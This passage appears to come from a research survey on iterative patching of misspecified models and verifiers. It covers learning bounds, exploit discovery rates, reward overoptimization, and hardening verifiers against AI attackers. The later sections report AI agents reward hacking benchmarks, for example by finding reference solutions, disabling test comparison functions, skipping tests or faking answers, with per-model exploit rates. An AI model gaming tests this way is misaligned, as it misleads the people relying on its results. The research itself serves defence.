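These limits hold only if the right answer to each case does not depend on the learner's prediction. Ben-David and colleagues cite an observation by Cover (1965) that without this condition, a learner can fail even with only two candidates, such as "always safe" and "always unsafe". If the right answer is always the opposite of what the learner predicted, the learner is wrong every time, while the better of the two candidates is wrong at most half the time.

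A patching loop can break the condition because the planner searches the finished model before it picks a plan. In the line example, the planner responds to each new line by picking the plan whose outcome that line predicts worst. The learner could pick its model at random after the planner commits to a plan, but the planner normally needs the model to plan.

Random errors in the trials are less harmful than a wrong set of models. Suppose one candidate model is correct, but each trial gives a false reading with probability at most γ < 1/2. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the learner's expected number of wrong predictions, measured against the true rule, is at most ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))). With 1,000 candidates and a 5% error rate, this is about 12, however many trials there are. A noisy sensor therefore doesn't make the loop endless, as long as its errors are independent and a correct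 model is available.

### Refitting a model that can't be exact

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a loop much closer to patching. In each round, a planner finds a good policy in the current model. The team then collects new data from the real system, half from that policy and half from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's demonstrations, and refits the model to all the data so far.

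They compare the policies from this loop with any other policy π′. On average, the loop's policies cost more than π′ by at most

planning error + c × H × (modelling error + regret).

The planning error is how far the planner falls short of the best policy in each model. The modelling error is the smallest average error in next-state predictions that any model in the class achieves on the collected data. The factor c measures how poorly the exploration source covers the situations that π′ visits, and is 1 if the coverage is exact. H converts single-step errors into errors in total cost. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and costs are discounted by a factor of γ per step, H is γ/(1 − γ)².

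The regret shrinks to zero as the rounds accumulate, but the modelling error stays. With a modelling error of 0.01, c = 1, a perfect planner and γ = 0.9, the remaining limit is 0.9, against a largest possible total cost of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of 100, so the guarantee is almost uninformative for long tasks.

The bound applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds, and therefore also to the best one, but not to the last. Ross and Bagnell do not guarantee that the policies converge, and in the line example the policies never do. Ross and Bagnell find that the last policy often performs equally well in practice.

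The even split between exploration data and the planner's own data also matters. In the least-squares version of the line example, the single result from the middle plan had almost no weight against the 100 from the ends. Ross and Bagnell call an even split crucial when no model is exact, because otherwise the fit can ignore the exploration data.

The bound implies that either the loop finds good policies or no model in the class has a low error on the accumulated data. If the best-fitting model still predicts those data badly, the team needs a better class of models, and more rounds of the same kind may not help.

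They tested the loop on a simulated helicopter. In one task the helicopter had to hover while its controls responded one time step late, a delay their linear model could not represent. The loop outperformed a method that collected all its data before planning, with each of three exploration sources. It eventually also beat the expert controller, which came from a linear approximation of the true dynamics. An older method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled.

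### How small an error a planner can reach

In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) work out how close a planner can get to the best plan when every available model is slightly wrong. They give each plan d numerical features and assume that some weighted sum of the features gives every plan's value to within ε. Each trial reveals one plan's exact value.

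A learner needs few trials to reach a modest target. It tests a small set of well-chosen plans, fits the weights by least squares and takes the plan with the highest estimate. With d features, this finds a plan within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best in at most 4d ln ln d + 16 trials. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, 104 trials are enough to come within 0.15 of the best plan, even if there are billions of plans.

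Getting within δ of the best plan can take an extremely large number of trials when δ is close to ε. For some sets of features, it takes at least ½ exp((d − 1)/8 × (ε/δ)²) trials on average. With d = 200 features, this lower bound is more than 30 billion trials when δ is barely above ε and about 250 when δ is twice ε.

The proof uses a set of plans in which one is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Each plan's features have almost nothing in common with any other plan's. If the weights equal the good plan's features, the weighted sum is exactly 1 for that plan and within ε of 0 for the others, so the class contains a nearly correct model. But a failed trial gives the learner almost no information about the remaining plans, so on average it has to test about half of all the plans to find the good one. For a million plans and ε = 0.1, this construction works with 11,053 features.

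Features used in practice may be much easier to learn with, since the lower bound holds only for the worst feature sets. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning can also require exponentially many samples, whether the learner models the dynamics or estimates action values directly.

The factor of √d comes from searching for the highest value. If a learner only has to predict the values of plans drawn at random from the same source as its training data, its average error stays close to ε, but a planner's choice does not come from that source. Lattimore and colleagues also study repeated choices with noisy results. Their bound on the total loss over n rounds has a term that grows like √n and another of about εn√d. They show that this is nearly the best possible when there are about as many plans as rounds, so in the worst case the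 loss per round never falls to zero.

### Models that are part of the world

Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that the physical world is never realizable for an agent inside it, meaning that the true world is never among the agent's hypotheses. The agent is part of the world it has to predict, so an exact model of the world would include an exact model of the agent. That model alone would need as much space as the whole agent, so the agent can't hold an exact model of the world.

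Predictions can also change what they describe. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road. The construction team will see the map and build a different route to prove it wrong, so no map drawn in advance can be right.

Without realizability, an agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or that it does so 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the agent keeps switching which hypothesis it favours forever. Its predictions still do almost as well as those of its best hypothesis, much as in the regret results, but its actions have no such guarantee. For AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, the known proofs that it acts well assume realizability.

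*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of the big world hypothesis. It models the environment as a universal computer, similar to Conway's Game of Life, and the agent as a small program running inside it. However large the agent is, its finite memory limits it, and in this setting any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. Because agents are scored on how well they keep adapting to new experience, the result is weak evidence about a team that wants correct verdicts on a fixed set of plans.

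The argument works only if the model must be exact. A patching loop usually needs much less, such as a correct prediction of whether a robot will stop before a wall. At 2 metres per second, that prediction is the same whether the friction coefficient is 0.6 or 0.61, so a model with the wrong friction can still be right about every plan being considered. People plan in terms of tables and chairs, not atoms, and *Embedded Agency* itself treats such high-level models as something agents need.

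Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world could still have the right model if it knew the laws of physics and the starting conditions, even if it could only approximate their consequences. This doesn't help a planner much, because it searches the approximate consequences, which contain errors.

Self-reference also has a theoretical solution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs a set of hypotheses that includes all computable universes and gives embedded agents a correct hypothesis about the world and one another. The construction relies on oracles, which solve problems that no ordinary computer can solve. Realizability is therefore logically possible for an agent that is part of the world, but nobody can run the agents in this construction.

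The argument is strongest for a model meant to cover everything, including the people who react to it. For a robot that has to stop before a wall, the remaining error could be zero or large, and only trials can show which. People's reactions matter for some ordinary machines too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warn that a million safe test miles would stop being good evidence about a self-driving car if human drivers got used to such cars and began driving more aggressively around them.

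### Enlarging the class or restricting the plans

If no model in the class is right, the team can add more models as data arrive. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) analyses this for an infinite list of classes, each with a finite Littlestone dimension. Lu's algorithm keeps a separate learner for each class and makes each prediction with the learner whose mistake count plus position on the list is lowest. If the truth is in class k, which has dimension d, the algorithm makes at most (d + k)² mistakes.

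For the friction threshold from the previous section, class 1 could contain thresholds with one decimal place, class 2 those with two, and so on. If the true threshold has three decimal places, the limit is (9 + 3)² = 144 mistakes. If it has six, the limit is (19 + 6)² = 625. A learner given the right class in advance would make at most 9 mistakes in the first case and 19 in the second.

The number of mistakes is still finite, but nobody can state a limit beforehand without knowing which class contains the truth. A team that has made 145 mistakes knows only that the truth is not in the first three classes. Lu proves that no learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes for every possible truth unless the possibilities form such a list of classes. If the truth lies outside all of them, the only guarantees left are regret bounds.

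Another option is to restrict the plans. If the planner in the line example may choose only x = 0 or x = 0.5, the line 2x is exactly right for both, and the loop ends at the middle plan. In the building, engineers could keep the robot on carpet, where a friction coefficient of 0.6 is correct. But the restriction may exclude good plans, and someone has to make sure the robot stays where the model is valid. Even a drink spilled on the carpet may make the model wrong there.

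### Predicting a range instead of a value

The team can also replace the single prediction with an over-approximation, a model that gives a range of possible outcomes for each plan. The range only has to contain the true outcome. If it does so for every plan, no plan can turn out worse than the worst outcome in its range, so there are no exploits to patch. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of model, where feasible, in their proposal for provably safe AI.

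In the line example, a flat line at 0.5 with a margin of 0.5 on each side gives every plan a range from 0 to 1. This is the narrowest band around a straight line that contains all the true values. But the guaranteed value is 0 for every plan, so the planner can't distinguish the middle plan from the ends. If the team requires a value of at least 0.5, it can't certify any plan with this model, even though the middle plan qualifies. The quadratic with a margin of 0.1 would guarantee the middle plan 0.9.

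Allowing for a range of friction coefficients similarly limits the robot's speed. On carpet alone, the robot can travel at up to 3.4 metres per second and still stop within 1 metre. If the model allows any coefficient down to 0.1, the limit is 1.4 metres per second everywhere, including on carpet. Allowing for spilled oil, with a coefficient of 0.02, lowers it to 0.6. If the engineers know nothing about the floor and allow a coefficient of zero, the only certified plan is to stand still.

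Statisticians have a general theory for such ranges, called imprecise probability. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) represents uncertainty as a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, and its rule is to choose the action with the best worst-case expected result. Suppose a bet costs 40 and pays 100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the chance of red is somewhere between 30% and 60%. The worst-case expected payment is 30, so the rule rejects the bet. If the true chance is 50%, rejecting the bet gives up an average gain of 10.

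A range can describe some things in more detail than others. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes models that specify one recommended action in each state and a minimum expected result for it, but leave the outcomes of all other actions open. Such a model can be correct about a world far more complicated than itself, but it gives the planner no reason to try any other action.

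The team does not always have to know the range in advance. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the learner has to learn the credal set and is judged against the worst-case value under the true hypothesis. This target is easier than the best result possible in hindsight, and it may be very low if the true set is wide. The approach also still relies on a weaker form of the assumption that a model is correct, because one of the candidate sets has to contain the world's actual behaviour. No number of results inside a set's predicted range proves that the set is right, although a single result outside it can show that the set is wrong.

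Ranges also tend to widen as plans get longer. If a position error can grow by 10% at each step, an uncertainty of 1 millimetre becomes 117 millimetres after 50 steps and almost 14 metres after 100. A planner could use the model to certify the 50-step plan through a doorway 900 millimetres wide, but not the 100-step plan. A robot that measures its position along the way narrows the range again, so over-approximations are more useful when the robot can correct its plan as it goes.

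## How optimizer strength changes the number of rounds

No planner, however strong, can exploit an over-approximation that contains every true outcome. Any other model has been tested only against the searches a team has run, so a stronger search can restart a patching loop that seemed to be over. A stronger search finds the same exploits sooner, finds others that a weaker search would never reach, and gains more from each one.

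If a stronger optimizer only finds the same exploits sooner, it saves time, but the team still has to write the same patches. If it reaches new exploits, it adds rounds. Larger gains from the same exploits can also add rounds if the team patches only exploits above a certain size. For example, the fast bounce under the Euler method has about 50 times its original energy after 100 steps, but only about 1.5 times after 10. A team that tolerates errors up to a factor of two would patch this bug only after running a planner that can keep the bounce going long enough to exceed that limit.

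### Common and rare exploits

Suppose a search has a chance p_i of finding exploit i in any one try. The exploit survives n tries with probability (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected number of exploits that remain after n tries is

Σ (1 − p_i)^n,

summed over all the exploits. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, use the same formula for software bugs.

Take a model with 100 exploits, of which 10 have a chance of 0.1 per try and 90 have a chance of 0.001.

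| Tries so far | Exploits left | New exploits expected in the next 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 92.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 85.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 81.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 33.1 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | Less than 0.01 |

After 100 tries the search has found nearly all the common exploits, but about 81 remain. New ones turn up about a tenth as often as at the start, so the team might wrongly think the loop is nearly over.

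If the team switches to a better search that raises the chance of finding each rare exploit from 0.001 to 0.05 per try, it would find about 33 exploits in its first ten tries and leave fewer than one after 100. The old search would need about 5,100 more tries to do as well. Both searches eventually find all 100 exploits, so the stronger one only saves time. The total number of patches differs only if the weaker search has no chance of finding some exploits, for instance because it can't produce the necessary actions.

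Real exploits seem to differ this much. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes 21 text games with planted flaws, and language models found and exploited some of these flaws much more easily than others of the same type.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, that the chances stay the same and that each patch removes one exploit without adding any. The last assumption matters most. If each patch adds r new exploits on average, and r is below 1, a simulator that starts with 100 exploits needs about 100/(1 − r) patches, which is 125 for r = 0.2 and 200 for r = 0.5. If r is 1 or more, the expected number of exploits never falls, however strong the search is. A patch that removes a whole mechanism can instead shorten the loop.

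### Thresholds for exploiting

A planner's chance of finding an exploit can also rise suddenly as the planner improves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine scoring rules that departed from the intended goal, in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different strengths on these rules, mainly by varying the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

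In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car merging onto a highway. The goal is short journeys, but the score is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the score because the many cars on the highway kept their speed, but left the people on the ramp stuck.

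Pan and colleagues found that the intended result got worse under five of the nine rules, and suddenly so under four of them. One Riverraid rule outside those five gave too little weight to smooth movement, and longer training under it helped at first but then made the agents worse at the intended goal. Another rewarded surviving without shooting. Larger agents trained under that rule did better by the game's own score, although some agents exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level.

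If an exploit appears only above a threshold in network size, testing with small networks can find nothing to patch. Pan and colleagues warn that following the visible trend will not catch every case, because the trend gives little warning of the jump at the threshold.

Among more recent language models, the more capable ones don't always exploit more. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a benchmark task. They confirmed an exploit only when the record showed how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected its grade. The rates below are for SWE-bench Pro, where the most common exploits involved finding the reference solution in the project's history.

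| Model | Passed tasks | Share with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Patches did not cause the fall at the end, since all these runs used version 1.0 of the benchmark. Part of the fall occurs because Luo and colleagues count only passed tasks, and a model that stops cheating on a task often fails it. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had exploited 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%. Not every model had the same access to the network and the project history, which may also explain some of the differences.

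*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) likewise found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 86% and 89% of its tasks. GPT-4o completed 80% and exploited 0.9% of the time. So a team can't judge how strong a model would be as an attacker by how often it exploits without being asked to. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem in their loops by telling the attacker to cheat.

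### How much optimization a score can take

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the gains from stronger optimization instead of counting exploits. They studied reward models, neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model as the reference and trained smaller ones (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its choices.

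In their simplest search, called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The researchers measure optimizer strength by the KL divergence, which says how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or roughly ln n − 1. If d is the square root of this number, the average score according to the reference is close to

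d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises, reaches its highest point at d = α/2β and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would give a worse answer by the reference, even though the small reward model rates it higher. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

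Reinforcement learning gave the curve d(α − β log d), which also peaks and then falls. Reward models with more parameters or more training data led to higher reference scores. Using a larger language model as the planner made surprisingly little difference. For planners with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the reference score was almost the same.

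Researchers have since found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the finding about model size. With a weak grader, about 39% of the criteria that models newly got credit for early in training were ones they had not met. By the end of training, that share had risen by about 25 points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

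In a small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), reinforcement learning on only 320 sampled answers raised the share of answers that a flawed verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical setup, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ. A team collects M comparisons between answers, and the planner may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. The average gain over the starting point is then at most

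σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the current prompt.

Aouad and colleagues recommend raising K in step with ln(pM), because a much smaller K misses possible gains, while a much larger K adds no gain and risks exploiting errors. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so choosing among ten times as many answers calls for about ten times as many comparisons. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only 38%.

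The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results in tests with a 70-billion-parameter reference model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The proof assumes that the team chooses the comparison pairs in advance, whereas a patching loop collects its data after seeing what the planner does. The proof also concerns average gains, so the planner could still find individual answers that are badly overrated.

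### Hardening a verifier with a weaker model

Developers often have to patch an environment before they have the models that will later attack it. Zhong and colleagues had already tested their patched verifiers against stronger models than the one that ran the loop. In October 2026, some of the same researchers published *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a study of whether running more rounds can make up for using a weaker model.

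Before the loop starts, their program moves the verifier to a separate workspace and copies over only the files on a list of what the agent is supposed to produce. The rounds then follow Zhong and colleagues' loop, with three attempts for an attacker that can read the verifier's code. The fixer, however, may also change the agent's workspace or the list of files. A solver again has to complete the task honestly after each change. The team also added a reviewer, which rejects any change that weakens a real check or alters what the task requires, and a rule that every honest solution collected so far must still pass.

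The loop runs for up to 15 rounds. It stops earlier if all three attacks fail, the fixer has made at least one successful change, and no earlier attack has earned the reward on the current version.

The loop for Terminal Bench ran on GPT-5.6-Luna. The team then attacked the results with three stronger models, which had three attempts at each of 102 tasks. The figures below are the shares of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

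| State of the verifier | Attack without help | Attack with known strategies | Attack with the verifier's code | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separated, before any patch | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 rounds | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

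Separating the verifier accounts for about 40 of the 58 points by which the success rate of unaided attacks fell. It barely affected attackers who could read the code, and nearly all of the reduction in their success came from the patches. The patches removed about 10 points per round at first, but only 0.8 per round over the last five. At that rate, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds, and the gains were still shrinking.

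The slowdown resembles the one in the table of 100 exploits, where a search finds the common exploits quickly and the rest slowly. Luna may have missed the remaining exploits, or found some but failed to produce a change that passed the three checks. More rounds with the weaker model kept helping, but after 15 rounds the stronger model still succeeded in most attempts when it could read the code.

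The other attackers and benchmarks gave similar results. With the verifier's code and three attempts per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at least once on 59% of the Terminal Bench tasks, and GPT-5.6-Sol on 62%. On 53 KernelBench tasks that the team hardened with the model Terra, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 91% with the code, although attacks without it almost never worked. On 155 automatically generated SETA tasks, the three attackers succeeded on 83% to 87%. Agents usually don't see the verifier in training and testing, so the lower rates without the code may be closer to normal use. Those rates would no longer apply if an agent found or guessed the code.

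Patching a batch of exploits at once worked less well than alternating between attacks and patches. In one comparison, the program collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated verifier and then made a single change, with the same checks. Opus 5, given the code, still succeeded in 83.3% of its attempts, compared with 63.1% after the full loop.

A patch can itself add something to exploit, which the formula for remaining exploits assumes never happens. In one task, agents had to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, and an attacker disabled the function that the tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the next attacker overwrote it. No collection of attacks on the first version could have included that attack, because the new function didn't exist yet. The fixer then moved the comparison into the test itself, and later attackers made up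 answers, skipped tests or ended the program early.

Opus 5 succeeded in 91.2% of its attempts when it had access to the code. The team also tested attackers without that access, and the comparison showed that information mattered a great deal even for the weaker model. When the team removed the three checks on patches, the success rate fell to 57.5%, but the share of honest solutions that passed also dropped, to 71.2%. The full loop cost about $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, excluding some of the judging and reviewing.

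The study has limits as evidence about future models. The team kept only tasks that Luna could solve after the separation, so the results offer little information about tasks beyond the weaker model's ability. The stronger models had only three tries and could not learn from the patched verifiers, whereas Tseng and colleagues' Go adversaries improved by training against each patched network. GPT-5.6-Sol judged which attacks had succeeded, including its own.

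### Software bugs

Software has the longest record of patching, and testers have long noticed that new bugs become rarer as testing goes on. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) starts from the observation that after t tests, the chance of failure in a large system is about k/t, for some constant k, whereas for a single bug it would fall exponentially. An engineer named Adams first measured this in IBM's mainframe operating systems.

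A large program has bugs of very different frequencies. A bug that affects a share ε of all tests survives t tests with probability about e^(−εt), so it adds εe^(−εt) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is largest when ε = 1/t. Testers have probably already removed bugs much more common than this, and much rarer ones hardly ever cause a failure, so most failures come from bugs with a frequency near 1/t.

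After t tries, each of a program's N original bugs adds at most about 0.37/t to the expected failure rate, so the total is at most about 0.37N/t. In the example with 100 exploits, the limit after 1,000 tries is 3.7% per try and the actual rate is 3.3%. But the limit applies only to further tests of the same kind.

If the failure rate after t tests is k/t, each tenfold increase in testing removes the same number of bugs, about 2.3k. With k = 10, going from 1,000 to 10,000 tests removes about 23 bugs, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. Brady and colleagues also show that testing removes the fewest bugs needed to pass the tests, because it leaves bugs outside the testers' focus untouched.

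Böhme and Falk found a similar pattern in fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs to make it crash. They fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time, then estimated the effect of more machines by speeding up the recorded timeline, assuming that machines share their results instantly. On these assumptions, 512 machines would need less than a minute to cause the crashes that one machine caused in about six hours. But finding each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines.

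The rate of new finds doesn't always fall smoothly. When a fuzzer ran on the libxml2 library for 90 days, the growth in the amount of code it reached went through two phases, with an unexpected increase between them. Extrapolating from the first phase would have underestimated how much more code the same fuzzer would reach.

### Fewer flaws or the same finders

A falling discovery rate could mean that the program has few flaws left or that its testers have found most of what they can find. A new kind of tester can help distinguish the two, because it should also find few flaws if few remain.

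Brady and colleagues report that, in their experience developing software, a debugging team makes quick progress and then slows down, but another tester given the program often quickly finds several important bugs. They suggest having different testers work in parallel, since each would then find bugs more often.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate at which different kinds of finder discover vulnerabilities as proportional to t^(−α), where t is time. Experiments gave α between 2 and 4 for simple random fuzzing, and about 0.4 for participants in a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Doubling the time cuts the discovery rate to an eighth of its earlier value when α = 3, but only to 76% when α = 0.4. In the paper's projections, the fuzzer stops finding vulnerabilities after a few months, while the other kinds of finder are still finding them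 ten years later.

The comparison favours the explanation that fuzzers exhaust the flaws they can find while others remain, but it isn't a controlled test. The figures come from different programs, and a bounty attracts new people with new methods over time. Developers also keep adding code that contains new bugs, so a steady rate of discovery doesn't prove that testers are still finding old flaws.

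AI systems now provide another test. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which relies on public reports, describes a collaboration on Firefox that led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Developers accepted about one in five submitted reports. The paper also puts the cost of a campaign with Anthropic's Mythos model at under $20,000, or less than $833 per finding, assuming at least 24 findings.

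Firefox has been in public use since 2004, and people had searched its code for flaws long before this collaboration. The 22 vulnerabilities therefore suggest that earlier testers had missed a good number, though some may have been in recent code. The paper gives no figure for what the older methods would have found in the same period. It also doesn't show how much a second search by the same AI system would find after the repairs, which would better measure whether that system is running out of flaws to find.

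Cheaper discovery may also shift the delay from searching to patching. The paper estimates that checking reports costs $255 to $2,545 per accepted Firefox vulnerability, assuming an expert needs between half an hour and two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Someone then has to write and review the repair.

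## What it means when the search finds no exploit

A patching loop usually ends because a search found no exploit to patch. What that proves depends on how the search chose the plans it tried.

If a search covers every possibility and finds no exploit, that proves there is none. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) compares a tic-tac-toe program written by a language model with the correct rules. Across all 5,478 reachable positions and all 16,167 moves between them, the two agreed on everything a planner would use. They disagreed only about which moves are legal after a game is over, which a planner never needs to know.

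When there are too many plans to list, a certificate can prove that none of them is an exploit. A certificate is an argument, such as a loop invariant, that covers every case at once and that a second program can check without repeating the search. Whether a proof lists every plan or uses a certificate, it holds only for the reference that the search used.

A random sample with no exploits supports a weaker claim, a limit on how common exploits are among plans drawn in the same way. A heuristic search, such as a trained attacker with a fixed budget, supports even less. A failed search shows only that one run from one starting point found nothing, and it gives no probability that the skipped plans contain an exploit. A team can repeat the search from many independent random starts and treat the runs as a sample, but the resulting limit applies only to how often further runs of that search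 would find an exploit.

### The rule of three

If each try independently finds an exploit with probability p, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After n failures, a team can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For 1,000 tries, that limit is 0.3%.

When the number of failed attempts, n, is small, the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is more accurate. The KernelBench loops that stopped on their own did so after three failed attempts. Even if those attempts had been independent, they would have ruled out only success rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

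A limit of 0.3% may also be too loose for a planner that tries many plans. If one plan in 1,000 is an exploit, 1,000 random tries will find no exploit 37% of the time. A planner that tests 9,000 plans, as the one in the Wall experiments did, would test about nine exploits even if it chose plans at random, and it would pick one of them if the model rated it highest.

The rule also requires the team to finish the model before drawing the test sample. This is easy to get wrong in a patching loop, because each patch responds to earlier tests. If the team draws 1,000 fresh tries for each of 20 successive versions and stops at the first clean result, bad versions have had up to 20 chances to pass by luck. Allowing for this doubles the limit to about 6/n, or 0.6%.

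Reusing the same tests costs far more. Aguilar Martín gives a limit for a program that may depend on the test sample but is at most ℓ bits long:

((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. For a program of 10,000 bits and 100,000 test games, the limit at 95% confidence is 6.9%. If the team had held the same games back until the program was finished, the limit would have been 0.003%.

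### Estimating what is still unseen

The rule of three uses only the fact that the search found no exploit. The Good-Turing estimate also uses how many times each thing the search did find turned up. It estimates the chance that the next try finds something new as the number of things found exactly once divided by the number of tries. If many things have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all.

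*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows the estimate from ecologists, who use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. Böhme fuzzed libjpeg-turbo, a program that handles images, and counted each distinct path through its code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimate of about one new path per 142,000 inputs. After a day, the estimate was one per 1.3 million. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths and no crashes. An undiscovered crash would lie on a new path, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one.

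The estimate would have helped the team with 100 exploits in the discovery-probability example. After 100 tries without patches, about eight exploits would have turned up exactly once, which gives an 8% chance of finding a new one on the next try. The true chance is also 8%, so the team would have had good reason not to stop. A normal patching loop can't produce this count because it removes each exploit after the first sighting. To get the count, the team has to pause patching and run the search repeatedly on one unchanged version.

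Böhme's estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can produce, and they assume that the chance of each find stays roughly constant. His fuzzer learned from its discoveries, which breaks the second assumption. Ten minutes into one run, he extrapolated that it would cover 71.7% of the program's statements within the next five minutes, but it covered 83.3%. The extrapolations over later periods were mostly within a percentage point.

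In the hockey experiments, the plain learner found only two shots in 20 runs, each many times. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that another run would find a new shot is therefore zero, and the rule of three puts the upper limit at 14%. Neither figure was wrong, but both apply only to the plain learner's search. RAID, which searched with a different reward, found eight more strategies.

### World models that passed the test and lost

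Aguilar Martín's July 2026 study measures this problem with a planner and a test that sample differently. Language models from the GPT-5.4 family received a game's written rules and some games played with random moves, and wrote a program to simulate the game. A program passed the test if it correctly predicted the result of every move in the sample. If it failed, the language model received the errors and tried again. A planner, Monte Carlo tree search, then used the program to choose moves, playing out hundreds of imagined continuations before each one. Its opponent used the same planner with the correct rules.

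On several small games, programs that passed the test were also correct, or almost always correct, in the positions the planner visited. These games included four-in-a-row on a 6×6 board, the board game Trike and army5x5a, a chess-like game on a 5×5 board. A missing rule matters only if random play rarely triggers it and good play often does, and such rules were hard to find. In Connect Four, the rules that strongly affected good play also decided between 12% and 38% of random games, so a sample of 40 games would almost certainly have included them.

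Aguilar Martín therefore added a tiebreak to army5x5a. If both generals survive for 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of random games, because most of them end early. Competent players reach the limit more often. Aguilar Martín says the tiebreak decides about half of competent games, but that seems too high, since only 27.5% of competent games reached the limit in a separate measurement with a smaller search budget.

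The first comparison used a hand-written program that was exact except for the missing tiebreak, so it isolates the effect of that error. The second used programs that a language model wrote from rules with or without the tiebreak. A draw counts as half a win.

| Planner's program | Programs that passed the test | Win rate | Loss against a fair match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules | – | 49.5% | – |
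| Hand-written, no tiebreak | – | 40.4% | 9.1 points |
| Language model, rules without tiebreak | 9 of 20 | 34.5% | 15.4 points |
| Language model, complete rules | 20 of 20 | 47.1% | 2.4 points |

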